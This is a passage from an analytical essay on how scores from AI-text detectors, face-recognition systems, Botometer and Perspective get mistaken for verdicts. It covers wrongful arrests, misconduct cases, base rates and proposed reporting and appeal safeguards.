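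Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma also spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, according to the OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026). The ACLU of Georgia says police had confirmed the match only by having an officer compare the photos. Like a witness viewing a lineup, an officer who compares two faces that the software has already paired will tend to find them similar.

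Police may also have contrary evidence and leave it out of a warrant application. Robert Dillon, a crabber in Florida, sued three law enforcement agencies in June 2026 over an arrest in a city he says he had never visited. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police used a false match to obtain a warrant while concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime. The case is open, and this is one side's account.

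### Where the score became a verdict

| Case | Score or match | Basis for the conclusion | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newby, Adelphi | Turnitin, 100% | Score and the professor's reading of the essay | Zero, workshop | Judge annulled the finding |
| International student, OIA | High Turnitin score | Not stated; university cited an admission that the student had not made | Retaken module, lower degree mark | OIA asked for a new decision |
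| Rignol, Yale | GPTZero flag | Conduct during the inquiry | One-year suspension, later an F | Lawsuit |
| Yang, Minnesota | Score in the file | Graders' judgment, sources, testimony | Expulsion | Appeals court upheld it |
| McGraw | Several flags | Disputed | No commission for the proposal | No proceedings |
| Woodruff, Detroit | Face match | Photo lineup | About ten hours in jail | Cleared, but lost her lawsuit |
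| Lipps, Fargo | Face match | Detectives' visual comparison | Nearly six months in jail | Released |

It isn't clear that anyone in these cases acted on the score alone. Somebody almost always added their own judgment, which was enough to comply with a warning such as "only a lead" or "not the sole basis". Such warnings require a second piece of evidence, but not that it be independent of the score. Detectives who look for a resemblance after the software has reported one are not making an independent check, and neither is a professor who reads an essay for the student's voice after seeing "100% AI". Lipps's bank records would have been independent evidence, and so are a student's drafts.

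The two kinds of software also make different errors. An AI detector is used on an essay whose author is already known, so its error concerns how that person wrote it. A face search is used to identify the person, so its error can implicate someone who has no connection to the case and may live in another state.

### What selected cases cannot show

All these disputes became public because someone complained, sued or spoke to a reporter, so they overrepresent people who can afford a lawyer or have unusually good evidence of innocence. Someone who was at home alone on the day of the fraud might never have cleared their name. Correct flags and matches, however, rarely make the news.

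The number of known errors is therefore weak evidence of how often errors occur. Tom's Hardware calls Lipps at least the ninth American to suffer such an arrest, and the ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen. Neither count comes with the total number of arrests that followed a face match, so the error rate can't be calculated. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 such arrests but 0.01% of 150,000. Both counts also leave out undiscovered errors.

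Complaints about universities have the same limitation. The OIA receives few about AI, and suggests that students with light penalties may not bother to complain. Lawsuits reveal even less about detectors. Of the six American cases that GradPilot lists, the student won one, the school won two, and three were pending. No court had ruled on the technology itself.

In a 2025 report by RNZ, Australian Catholic University said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals in 2024 after investigation, and had immediately dropped any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The share of dismissed referrals is not the detector's error rate, because it includes referrals that had nothing to do with AI, and because dropping a case for lack of other evidence does not establish whether the student used AI.

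## Reporting a score without adding a conclusion

Botometer, an Indiana University tool, scored Twitter accounts for signs of automation. Its developers changed how they reported the scores because people misread them, but researchers continued to use the scores to count people as bots.

### Botometer's redesign

The tool went online in May 2014 as BotOrNot. It extracted more than 1,000 features from an account, such as when the account posted and whom it followed, and a random forest returned the share of its trees that classified the account as a bot. Early users misread this share as a probability or as a degree of automation, despite an explanation on the website.

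Yang and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that most vote shares fell near the middle of the scale. A user who looked up one account and saw a middling score thought the tool was unsure about it, not knowing that most accounts got similar scores.

Version 3, launched in May 2018, changed the scores in three ways:

1. Platt scaling recalibrated them, which also spread them out along the scale.
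2. The website multiplied the result by five. An account at 0.8 now scored 4.0 out of 5, which nobody could mistake for a percentage.
3. A separate figure, the *complete automation probability* (CAP), estimated the chance that the account was a bot.

The CAP was necessary because the developers had calibrated the score on training data that they describe as roughly half bots, while an earlier study had estimated that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. They applied Bayes' rule with a base rate, or *prior*, of 15%. The next table shows how much difference the prior makes. It assumes perfect calibration, so Botometer's own figures would differ somewhat.

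| Score out of 5 | Chance of a bot if half of all accounts are bots | Chance if 15% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 15% |
| 4.0 | 80% | 41% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 61% |
| 4.75 | 95% | 77% |

With a 15% prior, an account that scores 4.0 is more likely to be human than a bot.

The developers surveyed visitors to the website between August and October 2018 and got 731 usable answers. More than 80% thought Botometer was accurate, and more than 80% found its scores easy to understand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents selected themselves and tended to be active users. People who had found the tool confusing and left were unlikely to answer. The survey also didn't test whether people understood the scores, and someone who misread 4.0 as "80% automated" would still find it easy to understand.

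Some readers still took the main score for a probability. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) describes Botometer's output as the probability that an account is a bot. Others used the score to label accounts. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* counted accounts above 0.5 as social bots and those below as human, and noted that some studies had used 0.3. If those scores were calibrated like version 3's, an account just above 0.5 had about a 15% chance of being a bot, given the developers' prior.

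### The dispute over false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected scores from Botometer version 3 every day for three months. The 4,134 accounts came from American and German legislators, openly declared bots, and a set that Botometer's developers had labeled. They resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used to study the 2017 German election campaign. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the threshold missed about 80% of all bots. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

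They also tried a CAP threshold of 0.25, which another study had used, and 45% of the accounts above it were human. A CAP of 0.25 is an estimate that three in four accounts with that score are human, so this result isn't evidence against the CAP. The mistake was to call every account above 0.25 a bot.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) gives a broader critique. In April 2018, the month before the redesign, 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter scored above 2.5, a figure that has been widely cited. By May 2019 the share had fallen to 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. But in the same month, 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists still scored above 2.5.

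Botometer had given 270,572 followers of German political parties a score above 0.76. Gallwitz and Kreil then inspected 109 of these accounts by hand and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, and the researchers found that any new account with a single tweet got close to the maximum score. They also checked 121 accounts that Dunn and colleagues had counted as bots in a study of vaccine tweets. People, including a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization, ran 116 of them. The other five were harmless automated accounts.

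*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replies that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different definition of a bot. Two of Botometer's developers, Yang and Menczer, helped write the paper. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, but Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts as human even if they posted headlines automatically or cross-posted through an app. Accounts of politicians and Nobel laureates are also unusual, because teams often run them with special software. Gallwitz and Kreil had also inspected only 0.04% of the flagged party followers.

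The objection about definitions has some merit, since several of the 109 accounts had posted through Facebook, Instagram or a game. But a difference in definitions can't explain the accounts with a single tweet. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also checked the accounts of all 27 German politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found this kind of automation in only one. Most of the others had hardly been active.

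Checking only 0.04% of the flagged accounts matters less than it seems, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many accounts people check, not what share of the total they check. Gallwitz and Kreil picked accounts at regular intervals from a sorted list, which should work about as well as random sampling. They found no bots among 109 accounts, so it is unlikely that more than about 3% of the flagged accounts were bots. But 3% would still be about 8,000 bots, so their "best guess" of zero is less certain than it sounds.

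Cresci and colleagues make a better point about the comparison with the election campaign. Keller and Klinger classed 9.9% of the parties' followers as bots in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8% with the same threshold in 2019, but they used a different version of the model. Platt scaling had since moved many scores out of the middle, which alone could have pushed many accounts above the 0.76 threshold.

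Botometer eventually lost its supply of data. In early 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to its programming interface, according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. *Botometer X Python API*, a page by OSoMe, the Indiana observatory behind the tool, describes the replacement released in June 2024, which looks up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Its sample output gives a number between 0 and 1 and the time of calculation, but no CAP. Indiana University's catalog entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, says that accounts with higher scores "exhibited more bot-like behavior when the score was calculated". This wording is close to face-value reporting because it describes behavior on a certain date without calling anyone a bot, but it lacks an error rate.

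### The case for face-value reporting

Botometer's developers could truthfully have published the California pediatrician's score and how often similar scores had been right, but calling the pediatrician a bot would have been false. A provider that reports only what it has measured can still be wrong about its test, but it doesn't make a false claim about each person the model misclassifies.

The person who receives the score often knows more about the case than the company that made the classifier. An instructor can ask a student for drafts and look up the course rules, while the detector company has only the text. A single label also can't suit readers who worry about different errors. In the Botometer survey, occasional users cared more about humans misclassified as bots, perhaps because many were checking their own accounts, while frequent users cared more about missed bots.

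A provider might instead adjust its scores to steer people toward better decisions. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues consider a doctor who tends to avoid surgery. A model that has learned this reports a patient's risk of getting worse without surgery as 0.9 instead of 0.7, so that the doctor will take surgery seriously. The patient may leave believing that surgery is the only option, although a strict diet and exercise could also work. If the doctor changes their practice because of a new study, the adjustment will be wrong until the model learns of the change. Two doctors may see different numbers for the same symptoms, and both may stop trusting the tool once they find out. Similarly, a detector company that lowered its scores because some instructors overreact would mislead the instructors who don't.

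Reporting scores for individual cases also lets other people find errors. If a study reports only that 9.9% of followers are bots, critics can't look up the accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil could check the vaccine study because Dunn and colleagues gave them the list of accounts and scores. They couldn't do the same with the original 2017 data on German party followers, because Keller and Klinger had not shared it.

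### Naming, scaling and qualifying the number

A percentage is easy to misread unless it is clear what it is a percentage of. Cen and colleagues list five possible meanings of a "20 percent chance of rain", including rain for 20% of the day, in 20% of the city, or on 20 out of 100 days with such weather. Turnitin's percentage is the share of qualifying text that the model flagged, but UW-Superior's *Canvas*, an official University of Wisconsin guide for instructors, wrongly says that a higher score means a greater chance that AI produced or altered the submission. Displaying "40% of prose flagged" instead of "40%" would help prevent this mistake.

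Changing a score's scale can prevent one misreading but leave others. Botometer's 0–5 scale no longer looked like a percentage, but researchers used its midpoint, 2.5, as a threshold. A new scale also breaks comparisons with old scores unless each result includes a version number. Cen and colleagues recommend alerting users whenever a provider changes its tool.

The error rate should describe cases with scores close to the one shown. *Botometer 101* (2022), a later guide for researchers, defines the CAP as the probability that an account with the given score *or a higher one* is automated. This definition makes accounts with marginal scores look more likely to be automated than they are. In the invented test of 2,000 essays, 90% of all essays that scored above 0.8 were AI-generated, but only 78% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 were. A provider that used the *Botometer 101* definition could report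 90% for an essay that barely reached 0.8.

The report also has to describe the test population, because users can't otherwise tell whether it resembles their own. Cresci and colleagues want researchers to check some of a detector's results by hand in each new setting rather than accept them all "at face value". They use the phrase in its everyday sense, but face-value reporting in the sense used here makes such checks easier.

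If the report includes a range, such as the 72% to 83% for scores like the student's, it should appear next to the test result, because an instructor who sees it next to the score might take it as a range for this student. Scores can also vary from day to day. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 27.2% of the openly declared bots and 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once in three months. When an account changes as its owner posts, the report should therefore give the date of the score.

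### OpenAI's verbal bands

In January 2023 OpenAI released a text classifier that sorted texts into five verbal categories, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, without showing a number (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder published the cut-offs and OpenAI's results on a "challenge set" of texts. The last two columns of this table were calculated from those results using Bayes' rule.

| Label | Score | Human texts with this label | AI texts with this label | Share AI-written if half of all texts are | Share if 10% are |
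|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% | 7% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% | 13% |
| Likely | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% | 24% |

If one text in ten was AI-written, three out of four texts that OpenAI's 2023 classifier labeled "likely AI-generated" had human authors. The labels "unlikely" and "unclear" were almost equally strong evidence, despite sounding different. OpenAI set cautious cut-offs, requiring a score above 0.98 for the strongest label and counting a wide range of scores as unclear, but this couldn't make up for a classifier that barely separated AI-written from human-written text. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its "low rate of accuracy" (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023).

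The labels would have been less misleading if OpenAI had measured the rates before choosing the words. It could then have replaced "likely" with "about three times as common among AI-written texts as among human ones", which is clumsy but would have shown an instructor how weak the evidence was.

### Withholding weak results

Sometimes it is best for a system to *abstain*, which means returning no score because the evidence is too weak. For inactive accounts, Botometer instead showed the score with a warning that it "might be inaccurate". Withholding scores for accounts with a single tweet would have removed more than a fifth of the false flags in Gallwitz and Kreil's first sample.

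Turnitin first added a warning to its less reliable AI scores and later stopped showing them. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company added an asterisk beside these scores, those below 20%, but left the number visible. Since July 2024 Turnitin has shown only the asterisk, and it no longer highlights any passages in those documents. It also produces no AI report for submissions with fewer than 300 words of prose.

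Because of the cut-off, an instructor sees only an asterisk for an essay at 19% but a number with highlighted passages for an essay at 20%, although the evidence is nearly the same. The instructor can also tell that an essay with an asterisk had something flagged, because a result of 0% appears as 0%. "No reportable result" would reveal less, but only if the company used it for 0% as well.

A provider could also base the decision on strength of evidence, reporting a high score only if such scores are at least ten times as common among AI-generated essays as among human-written ones. In the invented test, scores above 0.9 meet this threshold, with a ratio of 564 to 36, or about 16. The student's 0.87 has a ratio of about 3.5, so the instructor would see no result. This protects honest students with middling scores, but it discards weak evidence that an instructor could have combined with drafts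 or a conversation. Withholding a score therefore makes most sense where people are likely to act on the score alone, or where the provider has never tested the kind of text in question. The provider should record that it withheld a score, so that nobody later mistakes "no result" for "human".

### Four objections

Many people want a yes-or-no answer and will turn any score into one. Yang and colleagues describe Botometer's users as asking, "Is this account a bot, or not?" Forensic scientists who distinguish the source of a DNA trace from the activity that left it worry that if an expert addresses only the source, the court will guess at the activity.

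A face-value report should therefore include all the relevant measurements and draw no conclusion beyond them. If a company has tested how scores change when students use AI only to correct grammar, it should report that too, so that instructors have less to guess. If it hasn't, adding "this student probably cheated" replaces the guess of an instructor who knows the student with the guess of a company that doesn't. This reply is about who should draw the conclusion. It doesn't show that face-value reports lead to fewer false accusations, and none of the experiments on accusations described earlier compared such a report with a label.

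Critics can also point out that people skip or ignore disclaimers. Botometer's FAQ called it "tempting to set some arbitrary threshold score" and advised against it, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list published studies in which social scientists used fixed thresholds anyway. The best answer is to put the limitation into the result itself. An instructor can ignore a warning about scores below 20%, but can't quote a number that Turnitin doesn't show. Similarly, "156 of 200 essays with similar scores were AI-generated" shows that the other 44 were not, even to readers who skip the small print.

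A third difficulty is that any probability for a single case depends on a prior, which people may dispute. Gallwitz and Kreil note that Botometer's prior of 15% came from an earlier version of the tool, whose results nobody had verified by hand. They call it circular to use such a tool to measure how common bots are, because the answer depends on the prior or threshold the researcher chose. For an account that scores 4.5 out of 5, raising the prior from 5% to 30% raises the probability that it is a bot from 32% to 79%.

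Leaving out the CAP wouldn't solve this, because readers would then take the main score as the probability, which assumes that half of all accounts are bots. A provider can instead report how much more common the score is among bots than among humans, and show the result for several priors. Yang and colleagues mention letting users enter their own prior. A user could choose a prior to get the answer they want, but others would at least see the choice. The provider also has to calculate the ratio from suitable accounts. Botometer's ratio for new accounts with a single tweet was evidently wrong, and no choice of prior would have corrected it.

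Finally, too much caution can misrepresent a very accurate detector. OpenAI's classifier put its strongest label, "likely", on 9% of human-written texts. In the largest test described earlier, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. If a detector with that false positive rate catches 90% of AI-written texts, its flag is 4,500 times as common among AI-written texts as among human-written ones. OpenAI's "likely" label is about three times as common. An instructor who sees "results may be inaccurate" under both detectors' results would treat very different evidence alike, and might dismiss a flag that is almost certainly right.

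This is a good objection to vague disclaimers. Face-value reporting requires the provider to state strong results as plainly as weak ones, so the accurate detector's screen should show the one error in 5,000. It should also list specific remaining doubts. For example, the test covered abstracts from before 2019, not student essays, and a correct flag doesn't show whether the course allowed AI.

### One result screen, rewritten

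Suppose the instructor's detector shows this screen for the student's essay:

> **AI-GENERATED**
>
> 87% AI, high confidence
>
> This student likely used AI.
>
> Results may contain errors.

Using the results of the invented test, the provider could replace it with this:

> Version 2.1 of the detector gave this 1,150-word text a score of 0.87 on November 12, 2026. The scale runs from 0 (most like human writing, as this model measures it) to 1 (most like AI writing). The score is not a share of the text or the probability that AI wrote it. We tested this version on 2,000 first-year essays, half of them AI-generated. Of the 200 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 156 were AI-generated (78%; 95% interval for the test result, 72% to 83%) and students had written the other 44. The 78% figure falls to about 54% if AI-generated essays make up a quarter of all essays in your course, and to about 28%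 if they make up a tenth. We did not test lab reports, texts under 300 words, or essays that students wrote and then edited with AI. Drafts, notes and a conversation with the student can show what help the student used and whether the course allowed it, but this score cannot.

The score replaces the heading "AI-GENERATED", which hid the difference between this essay and one that scored 0.99. The next line rules out the two most common misreadings. Some instructors will skip this disclaimer, so the score also no longer has a percent sign.

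The revised sentence replaces "high confidence" with the test result because "high confidence" described the model's output, not how often it was right. The sentence includes the 44 human-written essays as well as the 156 others, partly because a frequency can make readers picture only the guilty. The interval is in the same parentheses as its rate.

The provider includes the lower figures for other courses because half of the test essays were AI-generated, which is unlikely to be true of the instructor's course. These figures assume that AI-generated and human-written essays each get such scores as often in those courses as in the test. The provider leaves the choice of prior to the instructor, but the 28% makes it hard to overlook that one is necessary. An instructor who expects little AI use may reasonably decide from these numbers that a score of 0.87 is too weak to pursue.

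The new screen drops "This student likely used AI" because the detector had no information about the student. It also drops "Results may contain errors", which was true of every result and so didn't help anyone interpret a particular one. Instead, it lists the kinds of text that the provider hasn't tested, the questions that can't be answered from the score, and evidence that might help answer them. The last line lets a student or an appeals panel repeat the check with the same version of the detector.

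With the more accurate detector, the layout would stay the same, and the second paragraph might read: "We tested this version on 5,000 human-written texts, and it flagged one."

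## Safeguards for applications built on a classifier

Suppose the detector company adopts the rewritten screen, but the university's instructors never see it because their submission system requests only the score. The system rounds 0.87 to 0.9 and displays "AI probability: 90%" in a red box beside the student's name. In the invented test, 78% of the essays that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were AI-generated, compared with 94% of those above 0.9, so rounding up makes the evidence against the student look stronger than it is. The label is also wrong, because the score is not a probability. If the system forwards every essay above 0.8 to the misconduct office, the office may receive only a list of names.

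Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored online comments for toxicity since 2017. It returns six scores, including threat and insult scores. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They criticize later work for keeping only the toxicity score and turning it into a yes or no. Researchers chose the thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

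The classifier's provider controls its terms of use, the names and versions of its output fields, and the tests it publishes. The application's developer controls the threshold, the screen design, and what happens after a flag. The institution using the application decides what evidence its staff must gather, how they hear from the person concerned, and who handles appeals.

### Permitted and excluded uses

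A provider can start by stating what its scores are not for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed short standard documents about a model's purpose and performance, includes an example for Perspective's toxicity classifier. The intended uses in that example include supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters, while fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals are excluded. The website of Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, also advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

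Some applications did these things anyway. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents an add-on for comment sections that rejects any comment above a toxicity threshold, which is 0.8 by default. The gaming platform FACEIT used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, and a ban is a judgment about a specific individual. Jigsaw (2021) presented FACEIT as a success in a press release, citing a 20% reduction in toxic messages. A developer who read the press release but not the model card could reasonably conclude that automated bans were acceptable.

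The same release describes an application that fits the model card much better. Coral warned commenters before they posted, and in a controlled study with the publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. A false alarm there takes up a few seconds of the writer's time, and nobody else has to form an opinion about the writer.

Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Applications that switch to a different classifier can't simply keep their thresholds, since a score of 0.8 from the new model may correspond to a very different error rate.

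Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a contract term that bars police departments from using the face comparison feature of its Rekognition service in criminal investigations, except to help find missing persons. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that this moratorium dates from June 2020 and that the company has not relaxed it. A contract term has more force than a line in a model card because a provider can cut off a customer who breaks it, but only if the provider finds out. The wording also leaves a gap, because the moratorium applies to police departments, while other clauses set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency", a broader group.

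### Fields that keep their meaning

An output field should keep its name, scale and version in every system that passes it on. Amazon's own publications describe its face similarity score inconsistently. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes a similarity score from 0 to 100 for two faces. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls it a measure of how likely the faces are to belong to the same person, and warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. In its 2018 advice to police, Amazon called the number a "confidence level". Someone who sees only "99% confidence" in a case file is unlikely to work out what the software measured.

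Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a base rate that the scores themselves didn't show. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that mixture, a comment scoring 0.8, Coral's default threshold, would have only a 17% chance of being toxic on a site where 5% of comments are toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A moderator might therefore have approved a long comment with abuse in its last paragraph because the score was low. A field showing how many characters the model had processed would have revealed the problem.

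### Minimum thresholds and Amazon's 99%

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photos of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the software's default confidence threshold of 80% was wrong for public safety work and recommended 99%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

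Amazon's advice on the minimum score was inconsistent. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, starts with an Amazon blog post, produced with a police client, that used 85%. After the ACLU's test, Amazon recommended at least 95% through a spokesperson and 99% in a company post on the same day. Gizmodo then reported that a police client's system displayed the five best candidates with no minimum score, and that Amazon had worked with the department on how to use it. Amazon first defended the arrangement by saying that people reviewed every lead, and later returned to recommending 99%.

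A recommended threshold has no effect if the application can ignore it. A provider that considers a 99% threshold essential for police work could decline to return lower-scoring candidates to police accounts. That would protect innocent people, but it would also lose some correct leads and take a decision away from the customer, which knows more about its own cases. For uses that can lead to an arrest, the protection seems worth those drawbacks.

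Even a strict threshold can't make a search of a large database safe. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so its 28 errors are only about two per million, yet one member of Congress in 19 got a false match. In an independent test reported by AWS, the false match rate at a threshold of 95 was about 1.2 per million in the worst-performing demographic group. At that rate, searching a million faces for one person would produce about one false match on average, whether or not that person was in the database. A threshold of 99 would produce fewer, but the test used sharp, well-lit photos, and a still from a surveillance camera may be of much lower quality.

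### Evidence, notice and reply

AWS also requires law enforcement agencies to have an "appropriately trained person" make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, based on an independent examination of the identification evidence. Agencies must train these staff and publish how they use face recognition. According to *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, official guidance for Medicare Advantage, a form of US health insurance, similarly allows algorithms to assist with decisions about medical necessity but not to replace an assessment of the individual patient.

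Requiring "independent" evidence may not be enough, since the term can cover a visual comparison like the one that failed in Fargo. An institution could more strictly count evidence as independent only if a mistake by the classifier would not make that evidence more likely to appear. A draft history meets this definition, but a second AI detector that responds to the same predictable wording does not.

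CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching center, does not recommend AI detectors for assessment, and the university has no license for one. In its 2026 guidance, CELT warns that instructors may treat a score as definitive even if they know its limits, and that accused students may have to prove their innocence. It also describes a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which flagged students face close examination while unflagged students who used AI escape it.

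The center also warns that an essay may contain private information and remains the student's intellectual property, so sending it to a company that has no agreement with the university requires the student's consent. Students should therefore learn about the check before it happens, not only when a penalty is likely. CELT suggests stating in the syllabus that instructors may ask students to meet and discuss their work.

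Advising instructors against detectors avoids false flags only if they follow the advice. An instructor can still paste an essay into a free website, and the university will have no agreed threshold and perhaps no record. Instructors who stop using detectors may also go back to judging essays by eye. CELT acknowledges that some instructors use detectors carefully and openly. If a university has access to a very accurate detector, a strict procedure for using it may be better than a recommendation that staff quietly ignore.

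Under such a procedure, a notice to the student would include the score and model version, the test results for similar scores, any other evidence, and the rule the student may have broken. The student would get it in time to find drafts and notes before a meeting. The notice should also list the kinds of evidence the university accepts, because a student who wrote by hand or in a program without version history may otherwise assume the case is lost.

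### Appeals

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. At Adelphi University, the officer who sent Orion Newby the finding also rejected his appeal.

The timing of an appeal also matters. FACEIT's players could appeal to a human moderator, but only after the software had warned or banned them. If one in ten wrongly banned players appeals, nine in ten wrongful bans stand even if the moderator reverses every one that is appealed. Abusive messages in a live game do harm within seconds, which can justify acting first. A university can usually wait, so it has little reason to impose a grade penalty before the student has replied.

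### Logging and retesting

An appeal also depends on a record of what happened. For the student's essay, the log should contain the exact text submitted, the score, the detector's version, the threshold, and the screen the instructor saw. It should also record who made the decision, what other evidence they had, and whether they agreed with the score. These records are sensitive, so the university should limit access to them and delete them when the appeal period ends.

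The log should include the classifier's version because retraining can change the scores, as it did with Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay with a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labeled toxic by 49%. An application with a fixed threshold could have lost about half its flags on such texts without anyone changing a setting.

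After the shutdown, nobody will be able to reproduce a Perspective score. If a platform rejects a comment on December 30, 2026, and the writer appeals in January, the only evidence of the score will be whatever the platform saved. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can continue to study the service, but these will not help most people with an individual complaint.

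AWS advises customers to retest periodically, because the service or the images they submit may change. An obvious time to retest a text detector is when a new version is released. Old results can also stop applying when the assignment format changes, students start using a new language model, or the rules on AI change. The university could keep a few hundred essays of known origin and run them again each time. That would reveal a large shift in the scores, but a few hundred essays are too few to detect a small rise in a very low false positive rate.

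### The six safeguards of Humpherys and Jones

Jeffrey Humpherys and Makoto Jones wrote their safeguards for medical models whose output feeds into a second calculation, as in the chest-pain case. Each safeguard pairs something that the developer supplies with something that a reviewer, such as a regulator or insurer, checks:

| Safeguard | The developer supplies | The reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
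| 1. State what the numbers mean | Definitions of the classes and the outcome, how people assigned the reference labels, the target population, and the base rate behind any probability | That nobody confuses the probability of a class, the risk within that class, and the risk among cases with that label; that labels can't silently become recorded facts |
| 2. Select models by their probabilities, not just their labels | Calibration and squared-error results for all classes, from data not used in training | Calibration of each class; that accuracy was not the only criterion |
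| 3. Validate the final risk | A risk table from the same population, and a comparison with the measured risk for each label | Results for subgroups; simpler methods and direct prediction of the outcome; whether the results carry over to the new setting |
| 4. Export a suitable summary | All probabilities, the final risk, or a partial list with the omitted probability, plus version numbers | That shortening and rounding preserve what the decision requires |
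| 5. Measure how often the label changes the decision | The share of cases in which the label and the full calculation lead to different decisions, in each direction | How the system handles cases in which the two might disagree |
| 6. Test users and retest after changes | Evidence that users can tell the probability of a class from the risk of the outcome, and a plan for updates and monitoring | What users understand and decide, not which display they prefer; new tests after each change |

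Humpherys and Jones describe these safeguards as proposals, not official requirements. They prove their mathematical results but present no evidence that patients do better when developers follow the safeguards.

The same approach works for the essay, where the outcome of interest is a breach of the course rules. Suppose a detector gives an essay a 50% probability of being AI-generated, a 30% probability of being written by the student and edited with AI, and a 20% probability of being entirely the student's work. In a course that allows AI for grammar, suppose that 95% of AI-generated essays, 25% of AI-edited ones and none of the others break the rules. The probability of a breach is then

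0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% = 55%

A system that receives only the label "AI-generated" would use 95%. This exaggerates the case against the student, whereas the label hid a danger for the chest-pain patient. If the university starts a misconduct case above 90% and a conversation above 20%, the student would face a misconduct case based on the label but only a conversation based on the full calculation. In a course that bans all AI, the probability of a breach for the same essay is 80%.

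The university could apply the six safeguards as follows:

1. It defines "AI-edited" with examples, and asks the provider which base rate the three probabilities assume.
2. It asks for calibration results for all three classes, especially AI-edited essays, where detectors have the most difficulty.
3. It estimates how often each kind of essay breaks the rules in each type of course. It can't use past misconduct findings for this if panels relied on the detector, because the detector would then be confirming itself.
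4. Its submission system stores all three probabilities and the version number, not just the top label.
5. At the end of each semester, it counts the essays for which the label and the full calculation would lead to different steps. This doesn't require knowing who cheated.
6. It gives instructors sample results, asks what they would do next, and repeats the exercise when the screen or the detector changes.

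Step 3 is the hardest because the university would have to find out how a random sample of students wrote their essays, perhaps through confidential interviews, and some students would not tell the truth. If it can't produce a credible table, it should report the three probabilities and not calculate the probability of a breach.

### SCHUFA and the scorer's responsibility

Providers often say that their customers make the decisions. AWS writes that the customer's workflow, not Rekognition, determines whether two faces match. The German credit agency SCHUFA used a similar defense, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it for scores that lenders rely on heavily.

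The credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. In CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrets, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

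Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the dispute was over whether a score is a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

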